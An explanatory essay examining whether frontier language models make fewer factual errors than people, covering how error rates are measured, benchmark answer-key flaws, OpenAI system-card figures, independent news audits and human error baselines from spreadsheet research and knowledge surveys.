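# Do frontier AI models make fewer errors than ordinary people, and will a shortage of good data limit their progress?

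## What does it mean for a model to err less than people?

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by producing text one small piece at a time. People now ask programs such as ChatGPT and Claude many of the questions they once took to a search engine or a knowledgeable friend. Some of the answers are false, and researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. People disagree about whether frontier models, the most capable models of the day, make more of these errors than humans do. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", but "in more surprising ways".

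The wording comes from Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), which credits the news site TechCrunch. Amodei was answering a TechCrunch question at a press briefing in San Francisco, according to *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (Gülen, 2025). Digital Watch's *Anthropic defends AI despite hallucinations* recounts that he also pointed out that broadcasters and politicians make mistakes, and conceded that the confident tone of a model's false statements might be a problem. None of these accounts contains a figure. Business Today also attributes a firmer version of the claim to him, backed by test results, at the VivaTech fair in Paris. That version deserves no weight, because the article dates from May and *VivaTech Press Conference Highlights* (Majors, 2025) dates the fair to 11–14 June.

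Amodei prefaced his guess by saying that the answer depends on how you measure errors. That caveat matters more than the guess, which is neither true nor false until someone settles which questions to ask, which people to compare the model with, what counts as an error, and how to score "I don't know".

### Four choices behind any comparison

The choice of questions can make the same model look excellent or hopeless. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (University of Sydney, 2026) describes a test of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The organisers first tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model got right. When they released the test in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests. The low score mostly reflects how the organisers picked the questions, and most people would do no better if asked, as the test does,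 to translate Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone.

The result also depends on the mix of subjects tested. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average gives law almost six times the weight. The natural sample for a claim about everyday errors is the questions people ask, in the proportions they ask them.

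The word "people" is just as vague. Suppose the question is whether two common medicines are safe together. A layperson might answer from memory or after five minutes with a search engine. Someone who answers the question online typically has some interest in the subject, though perhaps no training, and a pharmacist handles such questions for a living. If, with invented figures, a model gets 5 such questions in 100 wrong, the layperson 30 and the pharmacist 2, then the model errs less than the layperson but more than the pharmacist. A human baseline (the score of a group of people on the same questions) is therefore only useful with a description of the group and the conditions they worked under.

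Those conditions include the tools available to the model and to the person. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test of multi-turn conversations in four sensitive fields, including law and medicine. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Comparing a model that can search the web with a person who cannot therefore partly measures the effect of search.

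A model's error rate also depends on what counts as an error, and two reasonable definitions can give very different rates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the word hallucination for "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", which seems to leave out a hedged guess that turns out wrong. HalluHard checked whether each source that a model cited existed and, separately, whether the source supported the claim attached to it. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed the existence check 7% of the time and the support check 29.5% of the time. A fair human baseline needs both checks, because someone who names a real book but misremembers what is in it has made an error that a grader who only looks up the title will miss.

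Abstention, meaning an "I don't know" or a refusal to answer, can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a set of short factual questions for which a grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate*, which shares its title with the research paper, gives the results of two of the company's models. The last row below is calculated by dividing figures from the other rows.

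| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |

Per hundred questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22 right and 26 wrong, while o4-mini gets 24 right and 75 wrong. o4-mini is slightly more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors. If a grader awards one point for a right answer, awards nothing for an abstention, and takes off *p* points for a wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini earns 22 − 26*p* points and o4-mini earns 24 − 75*p*. gpt-5-thinking-mini therefore scores higher when *p* exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains more often.

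People abstain too, and how often depends on the format. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the writer recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests at school but never on short-answer questions. An exam that gives no points for a blank and deducts none for a wrong guess therefore tends to make people look more error-prone than they would be in conversation, where admitting ignorance is easy.

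Once all four matters are settled, the claim can be tested. One version is that a named model with web search gives fewer answers with a major error than adults who have a search engine and ten minutes per question, on a random sample of the factual questions people put to chatbots. Abstentions would be counted separately, because otherwise a model that always abstained would win. Testing a different version could easily give a different result.

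### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Error rates also depend on the unit being counted. The claim-level error rate is the share of separate factual statements that are false across a set of answers. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error or, in some studies, at least one major error. Because a single answer from a model can run to several paragraphs, the two rates often differ widely.

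Suppose that 1% of a model's claims are false, that every answer holds ten claims, and that the errors are independent, so that one false claim makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that all ten claims are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.904. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

If the claim-level error rate is *c* and each answer contains *n* claims, the share of answers with at least one error is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*. With fifty claims per answer, a 1% claim-level rate means that 39.5% of answers contain an error. A developer who wants only 1% of ten-claim answers to contain an error needs a claim-level rate of about 0.1%.

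The assumption that errors are independent is probably wrong. A model that has mistaken one person for another of the same name will get the birthplace, the employer and the books wrong together, and a mistake early in a calculation makes every later line wrong. Such clustering lowers the response-level error rate because the same number of false claims falls in fewer answers. Suppose 100 answers contain ten claims each, and ten of the 1,000 claims are false. The share of answers with an error is 1% if all ten false claims are in one answer and 10% if each is in a different answer. If errors are independent, the share is 9.6%, because two sometimes fall in the same answer by chance. With ten claims per answer, a claim-level error rate of 1% is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 10% of answers containing an error, and finding where a model lies in that range requires counting the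 answers that contain one.

The length of an answer affects how the model compares with people. Suppose someone answers in a single sentence that makes one claim, and is wrong 5% of the time. That person gets a larger share of claims wrong than the model in the example (5% against 1%), but a smaller share of their answers contains an error (5% against 9.6%, if the model's errors are independent). Neither measure is neutral, because the longer answer also contains more true statements, some of which the reader may have wanted. Length matters in real tests too. The Decoder notes that in HalluHard, models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more room for error.

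### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers usually measure error with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. These keys contain mistakes, and OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA is in error. That hardly matters for a model that gets 75% of the questions wrong, but it could account for most of the measured errors of a model with a 4% error rate.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks that researchers had largely moved on from because models already scored so well. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected the key where it was wrong and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One arithmetic problem described 14 bags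 with an equal number of cookies and 28 cookies in total, then asked for the number of bags, but the key gave 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they removed 26 of the 300 questions in their sample and corrected the answer key for one more. These 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although they put the flawed share at 5% in their introduction. The models averaged 10.1 errors on the original sample and 5.2 on the cleaned one, so about half of the apparent errors came from flaws in the test. The proportion varied widely between benchmarks. Average errors fell from 56.2 to 9.9 on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, but only from 20.5 to 19.5 on high-school mathematics.

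At least some of the last few percent of errors, then, are real mistakes rather than noise. Almost all the models in that study still failed some simple questions after the cleaning, though the models date from January 2025 or earlier and their scores are long out of date. In one question, a speaker stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". Most of the models failed to work out that "it" was the coffee.

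Vendrow and colleagues inspected a question only if some model disagreed with the answer key, so a wrong key that every model matched stayed in place and counted in the models' favour. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) looked for bad keys with a statistical method from exam design that estimates test takers' ability from the pattern of their answers. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of those it did not flag. Land also found that people who build new benchmarks from old ones copy the errors along with the questions, so agreement between two benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems.

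Wrong answers in a benchmark's key bias a comparison between models and people against whichever side errs less. Suppose 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a group of people is truly wrong on 20% of questions and a model on 1%, and neither ever gives the same wrong answer as the key. The people's measured error rate is then about 22.4% and the model's about 4%, so a true ratio of twenty to one shrinks to less than six to one. The bias can also favor the model, if the benchmark has leaked into its training text and it has learned the key's mistakes.

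### The objection to human tests

Some researchers think comparing models with people in this way is misconceived. Sühr and colleagues compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it had died. They argue that designers calibrate an intelligence test or professional exam on a particular human population, and that a score from outside that population may not mean the same thing.

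The technical form of the worry is measurement invariance. Write *X* for the answers to a test, *ξ* for the trait the test is supposed to measure, and *g* for the group a test taker belongs to. The test is invariant if

F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

where F is the distribution of answers. In words, once we know how much of the trait someone has, knowing their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. If this fails between people and models, equal scores do not imply equal ability. Psychologists place the problem under construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it sets out to measure. The bar exam is the standard example. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, observe that a student who passes has probably acquired what legal practice requires, whereas a model that passes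 has only been shown to produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. They compare the inference from score to understanding with the idea that a calculator "understands" mathematics because it is fast.

The objection is sound against claims about intelligence or professional competence, but much weaker against a claim about errors. The calculator example supports a claim of that kind, because a calculator gets fewer long divisions wrong than a person does, whatever it understands, and we can establish that by counting. If a model and a group of people answer the same thousand questions, and the model gives 40 false answers to the people's 200, we don't need a theory of the mind to conclude that the model misled its readers less often.

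The principle behind this reply, from *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), is that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* turns their framework into questions for policymakers about what the claim is, what the test covered, and what evidence connects the two. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes a similar middle position, arguing that researchers should not simply apply human tests to models, but that capability tests can still support inferences.

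Part of the objection still holds. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models, but they warn that a gap between models and people on one task may not hold on another, because models and people acquired their abilities so differently. An error count applies only to questions like those it covers, so a model's making fewer errors than people on trivia is little evidence that it will do the same on questions about medicines.

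### Tokens, pretraining and training compute

A model's abilities and errors come in large part from the text its developers train it on. A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model starts with random internal settings and tries to predict the next token of a text. Astral Codex Ten explains that after each wrong guess, the training procedure shifts the settings slightly towards the pattern that would have got it right, and that after trillions of tokens the guesses are often good. Researchers call the number of arithmetic operations this takes the training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model is unlikely to state a fact correctly from memory if the fact was missing from its training text or appeared there only in garbled form, so more and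 better text is one way to reduce errors. If good public text runs short and nobody has a reason to pay for more, developers will be less able to reduce errors this way, though how much this matters depends on whether the remaining errors come from gaps in the text.

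## How often are frontier models wrong on everyday questions?

The companies that run chatbots hold nearly all of the everyday questions that users ask. In August 2025, OpenAI tested four models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and published the results in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new models' safety and performance. The new gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. All four models could search the web.

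The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart, and the last follows from them. For example, if an average gpt-5-thinking answer contains 7.2 correct claims, and these are 95.5% of its claims, then it contains about 7.54 claims, of which 0.34 are false.

| | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | False claims per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
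| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 34 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 112 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 101 |

gpt-5-thinking did best, but most ChatGPT answers that month came from somewhere else. A piece of software called a router sent each question to one model or the other, and OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the model that answers most questions, with gpt-5-thinking kept for harder ones. A major error in about one answer in nine is therefore closer to what a typical user met than one in twenty.

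For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were false, including minor errors, and 4.8% of answers contained at least one major error. The chart doesn't show the share of answers with an error of any size, but it must be between 4.8% and 34%. Answers averaged 7.54 claims, so there were about 34 false claims per 100 answers, and the share would reach 34% only if each fell in a different answer. If errors were independent and every answer had the same number of claims, the share would be 1 − 0.955^7.54, or about 29%. An accurate error rate for these answers could therefore be near 5% or near 30%, depending on whether minor errors are counted.

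### How a model grades the answers

OpenAI used another language model, with web access, to find the errors. This grader picked out the factual claims in an answer, checked them and marked any errors as major or minor. OpenAI describes in more detail a similar procedure that it ran on two public sets of prompts, LongFact (requests for detailed information about a person, place or concept) and FActScore (requests for biographies). In that procedure, o3 first listed every relevant claim in the answer. Another copy of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, looked them up online and marked each one true, false or unsure.

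To test the grader used on ChatGPT prompts, the company had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. Their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which they took as grounds for trusting it.

The 75% agreement rate is some reassurance, but it is hard to convert into a margin of error. The grader faulted only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims. If people had also faulted at most 4.5% of the claims in the same answers, they and the grader could have disagreed on at most 9%. The 25% disagreement rate means either that the validation sample contained far more doubtful claims than gpt-5-thinking's answers do, or that people rejected many claims the grader accepted.

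When a grader marks true claims as false, the measured gap between models shrinks, as it does when answer keys are wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly faults 2% of true ones. A model with 4% of its claims false would get a measured rate of 5.1%, and more than a third of its recorded errors would be the grader's mistakes. A model with 12% false would get 11.4%. The measured gap would be only a little over twofold when the true gap is threefold, so OpenAI's new models could be further ahead of its old ones than the chart shows.

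Other weaknesses make a model look better than it is. A grader that checks only stated claims will miss omissions. For example, an answer about whether two medicines are safe together could describe each drug accurately but leave out a dangerous interaction, and every claim in it would be true. The human check would not reveal claims that the grader failed to extract, because people judged only the claims it did extract. A grader trained on much the same text as the model may also share its misconceptions, although it should catch many of these by looking things up.

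o3's answers to the LongFact and FActScore prompts were graded by o3 itself, which might have been expected to flatter it. Even so, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on those prompts, with or without browsing. On ChatGPT users' prompts its claim-level rate was only 2.8 times lower. Both results favour the newer model, but anyone who wants to know how much ordinary users gained should go by the smaller one.

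### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reports error rates on a set of ChatGPT queries. When the models could search, 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained errors, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, which is the 30% reduction the company advertised. Without search, when the models relied on what they had learned in training, the rate fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%.

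These figures come from the highest reasoning setting available, which few people use for a quick question. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it ran its safety evaluations at the lowest settings because those account for the vast majority of usage (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). OpenAI was also more restrained in the GPT-5.2 system card, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), than in the announcement it published the same day. In the card, the company judged GPT-5.2 Thinking "on par with (or slightly better) than its predecessors" on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations.

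The increase from 4.8% in August to 6.1% in December doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. The August figure is the share of answers with a major error, whereas the December announcement refers simply to errors, and the company may have changed the prompts or the grader in between. Each set of results is useful mainly for comparing the models tested together.

The GPT-5.2 card also has the lowest figure in the series, a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in all five subject areas OpenAI examined: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI defined "hallucination rate" as a share of claims. If the term means the same here, a rate just under 1% would leave an error in up to about 7% of answers containing seven or eight claims.

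In 2026 the company changed what it measured. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, it used three sets of prompts on which it expected models to do badly:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that are heavy on facts
- conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which it calls high-stakes

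OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not show how common errors are in ordinary use. It chose hard prompts because they make differences between models easier to detect. If two models are wrong on 1% and 2% of ordinary prompts, it takes many prompts to tell them apart.

GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the high-stakes prompts, according to OpenAI's announcement. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. If the high-stakes prompts and the grader stayed the same, Sol makes about 19 false claims for every 100 that GPT-5.3 Instant made (0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19). That is a large improvement within a year, but a fall to a fifth of the old rate could be from 20% to 4% or from 5% to 1%, and the difference matters to a user deciding whether to double-check an answer.

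The August results also differ between paying and free users. ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, while free users got a different default model, apparently the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna cut errors by over 60% on high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets. On fact-heavy conversations, Luna therefore made about 70 errors for every 40 of Sol's.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a still narrower test of the model, which has been the company's flagship since September 2026. The test uses only conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. It measures how often a model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings. OpenAI warns against reading the absolute rates as error rates in ordinary use, which it expects to be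 much lower.

Comparisons on flagged conversations also tend to favour new models. Two equally good models might each get 10% of questions wrong, with unrelated errors. If both are then tested on the questions the older model got wrong, the older one may fail nearly all of them again while the newer one fails 10%. The real effect will be smaller, because models find many of the same questions hard and do not always repeat their mistakes. It also does not explain all the recent progress, since Sol improved about as much on fact-heavy conversations, which OpenAI did not select from flagged failures. Flagged conversations also miss errors that users don't notice, such as a plausible wrong date that nobody checks.

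### Six chatbots and the day's news

Outsiders rarely have access to users' conversations, so they write their own questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, describes one of the more careful audits. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers took that day's reporting from six regional BBC services (US and Canada, Afrique, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) and wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service. They put the 2,100 questions to six commercial chatbots and collected 12,600 answers. The questions covered details such as exact figures, places and named sources.

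*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on events that had happened within the day, which they could hardly have learned about in training. Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. The other three were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that came last. Across all six, 1,497 answers were wrong, or 11.9%. The paper calls this performance that would have been hard to anticipate even recently.

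For the same reason, the audit largely tests how well chatbots search. Suzgun and Zou had three language models sort the wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a related source with different facts and answered from that. When a chatbot did retrieve a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

The chatbots' average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the regional services but 79.3% for Hindi, where every chatbot did worst. Excluding GPT-4o-mini, the chatbots were wrong on about 16% of Hindi questions and 5–8% of the others. They read and write Hindi fluently, but when they could not find the Hindi article, they tended to use an English one about the same subject. In answers to Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site, including Hindi news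 outlets. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made the chatbots more likely to use English sources.

One of the Hindi errors suggests that the audit may count some correct answers as wrong. The chatbot was asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, but the chatbot answered 10%, based on an industry website that gave the widely circulated figure of 10–12%. This differs from the BBC's figure, but someone would have to find out which source is right to know whether the answer is wrong. If every answer that came from a different source were accepted, the overall error rate would fall from 11.9% to about 8%. The true rate is probably somewhere between, since some of those sources will have been out of date or about something slightly different.

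The ranking of the chatbots also needs care, because a test built from BBC articles puts companies that respect the BBC's restrictions on automated copying at a disadvantage. The BBC has threatened legal action against AI companies that ignore those restrictions. Grok 4 cited a BBC page in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Access can't fully explain the ranking, though, because Gemini 3 Flash came first while citing the BBC in only 6.9% of its answers.

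#### Open answers and mistaken questions

Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when Suzgun and Zou had chatbots answer in their own words, as they usually do in everyday use, instead of choosing from five options. A drop of that size would raise even the best system's error rate from about 4% to about 21%.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. If a chatbot can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, it will get *k* + (1 − *k*)/5 of them right. Average accuracy was 88.1%, which gives *k* ≈ 85.1%, so guessing accounts for about three points. The options probably also help by showing the chatbot what kind of detail is needed and letting it discard a figure that is not on the list. For example, if it finds "10%" but the choices include only "7%", the mismatch is a reason to keep looking.

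Real questions also contain mistakes. For four days, the researchers added one false detail, such as a wrong attribution, to each of the US and Canada questions. The four leading models they tested had scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%.

Noticing the false detail and answering correctly were separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% and got 46% right. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but had the best score, because its searches often found the correct facts anyway. I would not treat all these wrong answers as equally bad, because a reader who is told that the question rests on a mistake is better off than one who isn't, even if the final answer is wrong.

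How much this adds to everyday error depends on how often people ask flawed questions, which the audit did not measure. If one question in ten were flawed in this way, a chatbot that got 8% of sound questions and 54% of flawed ones wrong would have an overall error rate of 12.6%. If one in a hundred were flawed, the rate would be 8.5%.

### Why the figures run from 5% to over 50%

Other audits have produced much higher figures. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries judge about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, ran a test of 3,136 prompts and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections.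 A September 2026 study of finance questions found that 57% of the answers were wrong.

The reported rates differ partly because graders counted different problems. The EBU and BBC's 45% includes poor sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. False attributions harm broadcasters by crediting them with claims they never made, but only the 20% figure is comparable with OpenAI's rate of major errors.

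Forum AI's 36% counts answers with a factual error. By the calculation above, up to 34% of gpt-5-thinking's answers to ChatGPT users could have contained a major or minor error, even though fewer than 5% contained a major one. So a developer could report 5% and an auditor 36% without disagreeing about how good the model is. Different ways of counting don't explain every difference, however. If errors were independent, about 10% of claims would have to be false for 57% of eight-claim answers to contain an error. That is at least ten times the rate OpenAI reported for finance and tax prompts, so the finance study must also differ from OpenAI's test in its questions, its models or the strictness of its grading.

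The measured error rate can depend as much on which questions are chosen as on how errors are counted. OpenAI's rate of under 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking covers the legal questions that ChatGPT users ask. On the deliberately difficult legal questions in *HalluHard* (2026), the same model hallucinated at a rate of 35.6% with web search. Auditors tend to choose subjects in which mistakes are harmful and the details change, such as elections, finance and UK public services (the subject chosen by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit). This is a sensible way to look for harm, but it leaves out the recipes, grammar questions and school history that are also part of everyday use, and on which models probably do better.

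Search also affects how often models are wrong, by an amount that depends on the question. On ChatGPT queries, it cut the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers that contained errors from 12.0% to 6.1%. On HalluHard's legal questions, it brought no improvement (33.5% without search and 35.6% with it). Models need search to answer questions about breaking news, and they fail to answer correctly when the search fails.

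Finally, the audits test different products at different times. The EBU and BBC collected their answers in mid-2025, before GPT-5 came out. An auditor who wants to know what the public sees will use free versions at default settings, whereas a developer may legitimately report what its best model can do at full effort.

The best available estimate is that OpenAI's 2025 models made a serious error in 5% to 12% of answers to ordinary questions, depending on the model and whether it could search. That estimate relies on the company's own grader and on prompts that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI's 2026 models almost certainly do better, because error rates fell so much on harder prompts, but the cards for GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 and Astra include no rate for ordinary traffic. The figures below are all error rates of some kind, but very few of them can be compared directly.

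| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | OpenAI, August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking's answers with a major error; ChatGPT prompts, search on |
| 11.6% | OpenAI, August 2025 | The same for gpt-5-main, which answered most questions |
| 6.1% | OpenAI, December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers with errors; ChatGPT queries, search on, maximum effort |
| 12.0% | OpenAI, December 2025 | The same without search |
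| Under 1% | OpenAI, December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate in each of five subject areas, search on |
| 4.4% | Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Wrong multiple-choice answers about same-day news, best of six chatbots |
| 20.7% | Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Wrong answers to the Hindi questions, average of six chatbots |
| 81% | Stanford HAI, February 2026 | GPT-5's wrong answers when the question contained a false detail |
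| 20% | EBU and BBC, 2025 | News answers with a major inaccuracy, as judged by journalists |
| 45% | EBU and BBC, 2025 | News answers with any significant problem, including sourcing |
| Nearly 36% | Forum AI | Answers about elections with a factual error |
| 57% | Finance study, September 2026 | Answers to finance questions marked wrong |

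## How often are people wrong?

Studies of people working without AI have found error rates from about 1% to well over 50%. People rarely make mistakes on simple, familiar steps. They do much worse when answering survey questions about money or science, and a long document nearly always contains a mistake. A model can therefore do better or worse than "ordinary people" depending on which study is used for the comparison.

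### Slips in simple tasks

Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors at the University of Hawai'i, has collected measurements of human error from many fields, including writing, programming and arithmetic. According to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), researchers in the 1980s noticed that people in quite different fields made errors at nearly the same rate when their tasks were about equally demanding. They called this the base error rate, the long-run number of errors per 100 actions. It is usually between 1% and 5% for simple but nontrivial actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of a program. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) puts it at 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions such as typing a word.

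To measure such a rate, researchers have to decide what counts as one action and then find the errors. In a laboratory, they can set a task with a known solution. In a workplace, inspectors check finished work line by line, but they miss some mistakes. Neither method counts the errors people correct before they finish, so people make more errors than their finished work suggests. Panko describes a 1984 study in which Allwood observed students solving mathematical problems. The students corrected many of their own errors, sometimes during a routine check when they had no reason to think anything was wrong.

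Stress and inexperience also raise error rates. Panko reproduces estimates by Swain and Guttman (1983) for work that requires diagnosis and decisions. Under moderately high stress, experienced workers make errors at five times the normal rate, and people with less than six months in the job at ten times. A normal rate of 2% would rise to 10% for experienced workers and 20% for new ones.

The compilation on Panko's website lists an error rate of about 1.5% for five-digit multiplication, but this is weak evidence that people get 98 or 99 out of 100 long multiplications right. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes 25 single-digit products before any adding, so to get only 1.5% of the multiplications wrong, people could get no more than about 0.06% of those products wrong. *Supplemental Data and Analyses* covers a psychology experiment in which people who answered single-digit problems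 in around two seconds got between 1% and 15% wrong, and did worst on problems like 8 × 9 = 72. Either the 1.5% figure counts errors in something smaller than a whole multiplication, or the people in the studies it comes from worked slowly and checked their work.

Panko's base error rate of 1% to 5% is not directly comparable with the 4.5% of claims that were false in gpt-5-thinking's answers to ChatGPT users. Panko's rate measures how often people slip at something they know how to do, whereas the accuracy of a chatbot's claims depends mostly on whether it has the facts. A better comparison would be a model's error rate when it does arithmetic without a calculator or copies figures out of a document it has been given.

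### What adults know about money and science

Surveys of public knowledge show much higher error rates. In *A decade of tracking financial literacy in America*, Yakoboski, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of 3,602 US adults 28 questions about personal finance. The average adult got 47% right, and the average has never exceeded 52% in the ten years the survey has asked these questions. A quarter of adults got seven or fewer right. Average scores ranged from 38% for the youngest generation to 54% for baby boomers.

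The 53% of answers that weren't correct include many from people who said they didn't know, so people are wrong about money less often than that. GFLEC's *The P-Fin 8 Index* (2026), from the research centre that runs the survey with the TIAA Institute, breaks down the responses to eight of the questions, chosen to represent all 28. The last column and bottom row below are calculated from the other figures, and the table leaves out the 1% or 2% of people who skipped each question.

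| Question | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Wrong, as a share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a worker's salary might have gone up | 56% | 14% | 30% | 20% |
| What a household budget cannot be used for | 49% | 24% | 26% | 33% |
| What savings will buy if they earn 2% and inflation is 3% | 48% | 25% | 25% | 34% |
| Whether a broad mutual fund is safer than one company's stock | 54% | 10% | 35% | 16% |
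| How soon an unpaid debt doubles at 20% a year | 40% | 29% | 30% | 42% |
| Which insurance a healthy, single worker of 25 most likely needs | 27% | 46% | 26% | 63% |
| Which of two lotteries has the higher expected winnings | 46% | 22% | 30% | 32% |
| Which investment advice is unsuitable for the person | 46% | 16% | 36% | 26% |
| Average | 46% | 23% | 30% | 34% |

Across the eight questions, people gave a wrong answer 23% of the time on average, or 34% if we leave out the questions they didn't attempt. If everyone who chose "don't know" had instead picked one of the three other choices at random, about 43% of answers would have been wrong. If anything other than a right answer counts as an error, the error rate is 54%.

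Some of the right answers are probably luck as well. If every wrong answer came from a random guess, people guessed about 35% of the time, were right on a third of those guesses, and actually knew the answer only about 34% of the time. That is likely to be too low, since some people who answer wrongly hold a definite but mistaken belief. On the insurance question, though, those who answered did hardly better than chance. They were wrong 63% of the time, and random guessing would have made them wrong 67% of the time. (The answer is disability insurance.)

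People do somewhat better on basic science. Pew Research Center's *What Americans know about science* (2019) describes an 11-question quiz taken by 4,464 US adults. They got 6.7 right on average, or 61%, and 39% got nine or more, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2019). Averages like these depend heavily on which questions the researchers choose. In an earlier Pew quiz, 73% of people could tell astrology from astronomy, but only 34% knew that water boils at a lower temperature in Denver than in Los Angeles.

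The error rate also depends on how a survey counts people who aren't sure. On Pew's astrology question, 73% answered correctly, 22% chose astronomy, and 5% gave another wrong answer. These add up to 100%, so there is no separate figure for people who weren't sure. When Pew asked in 2019 what the scientific method produces, 15% chose the wrong description and another 17% said they were not sure. Counting the unsure as wrong would raise the error rate from 15% to 32%.

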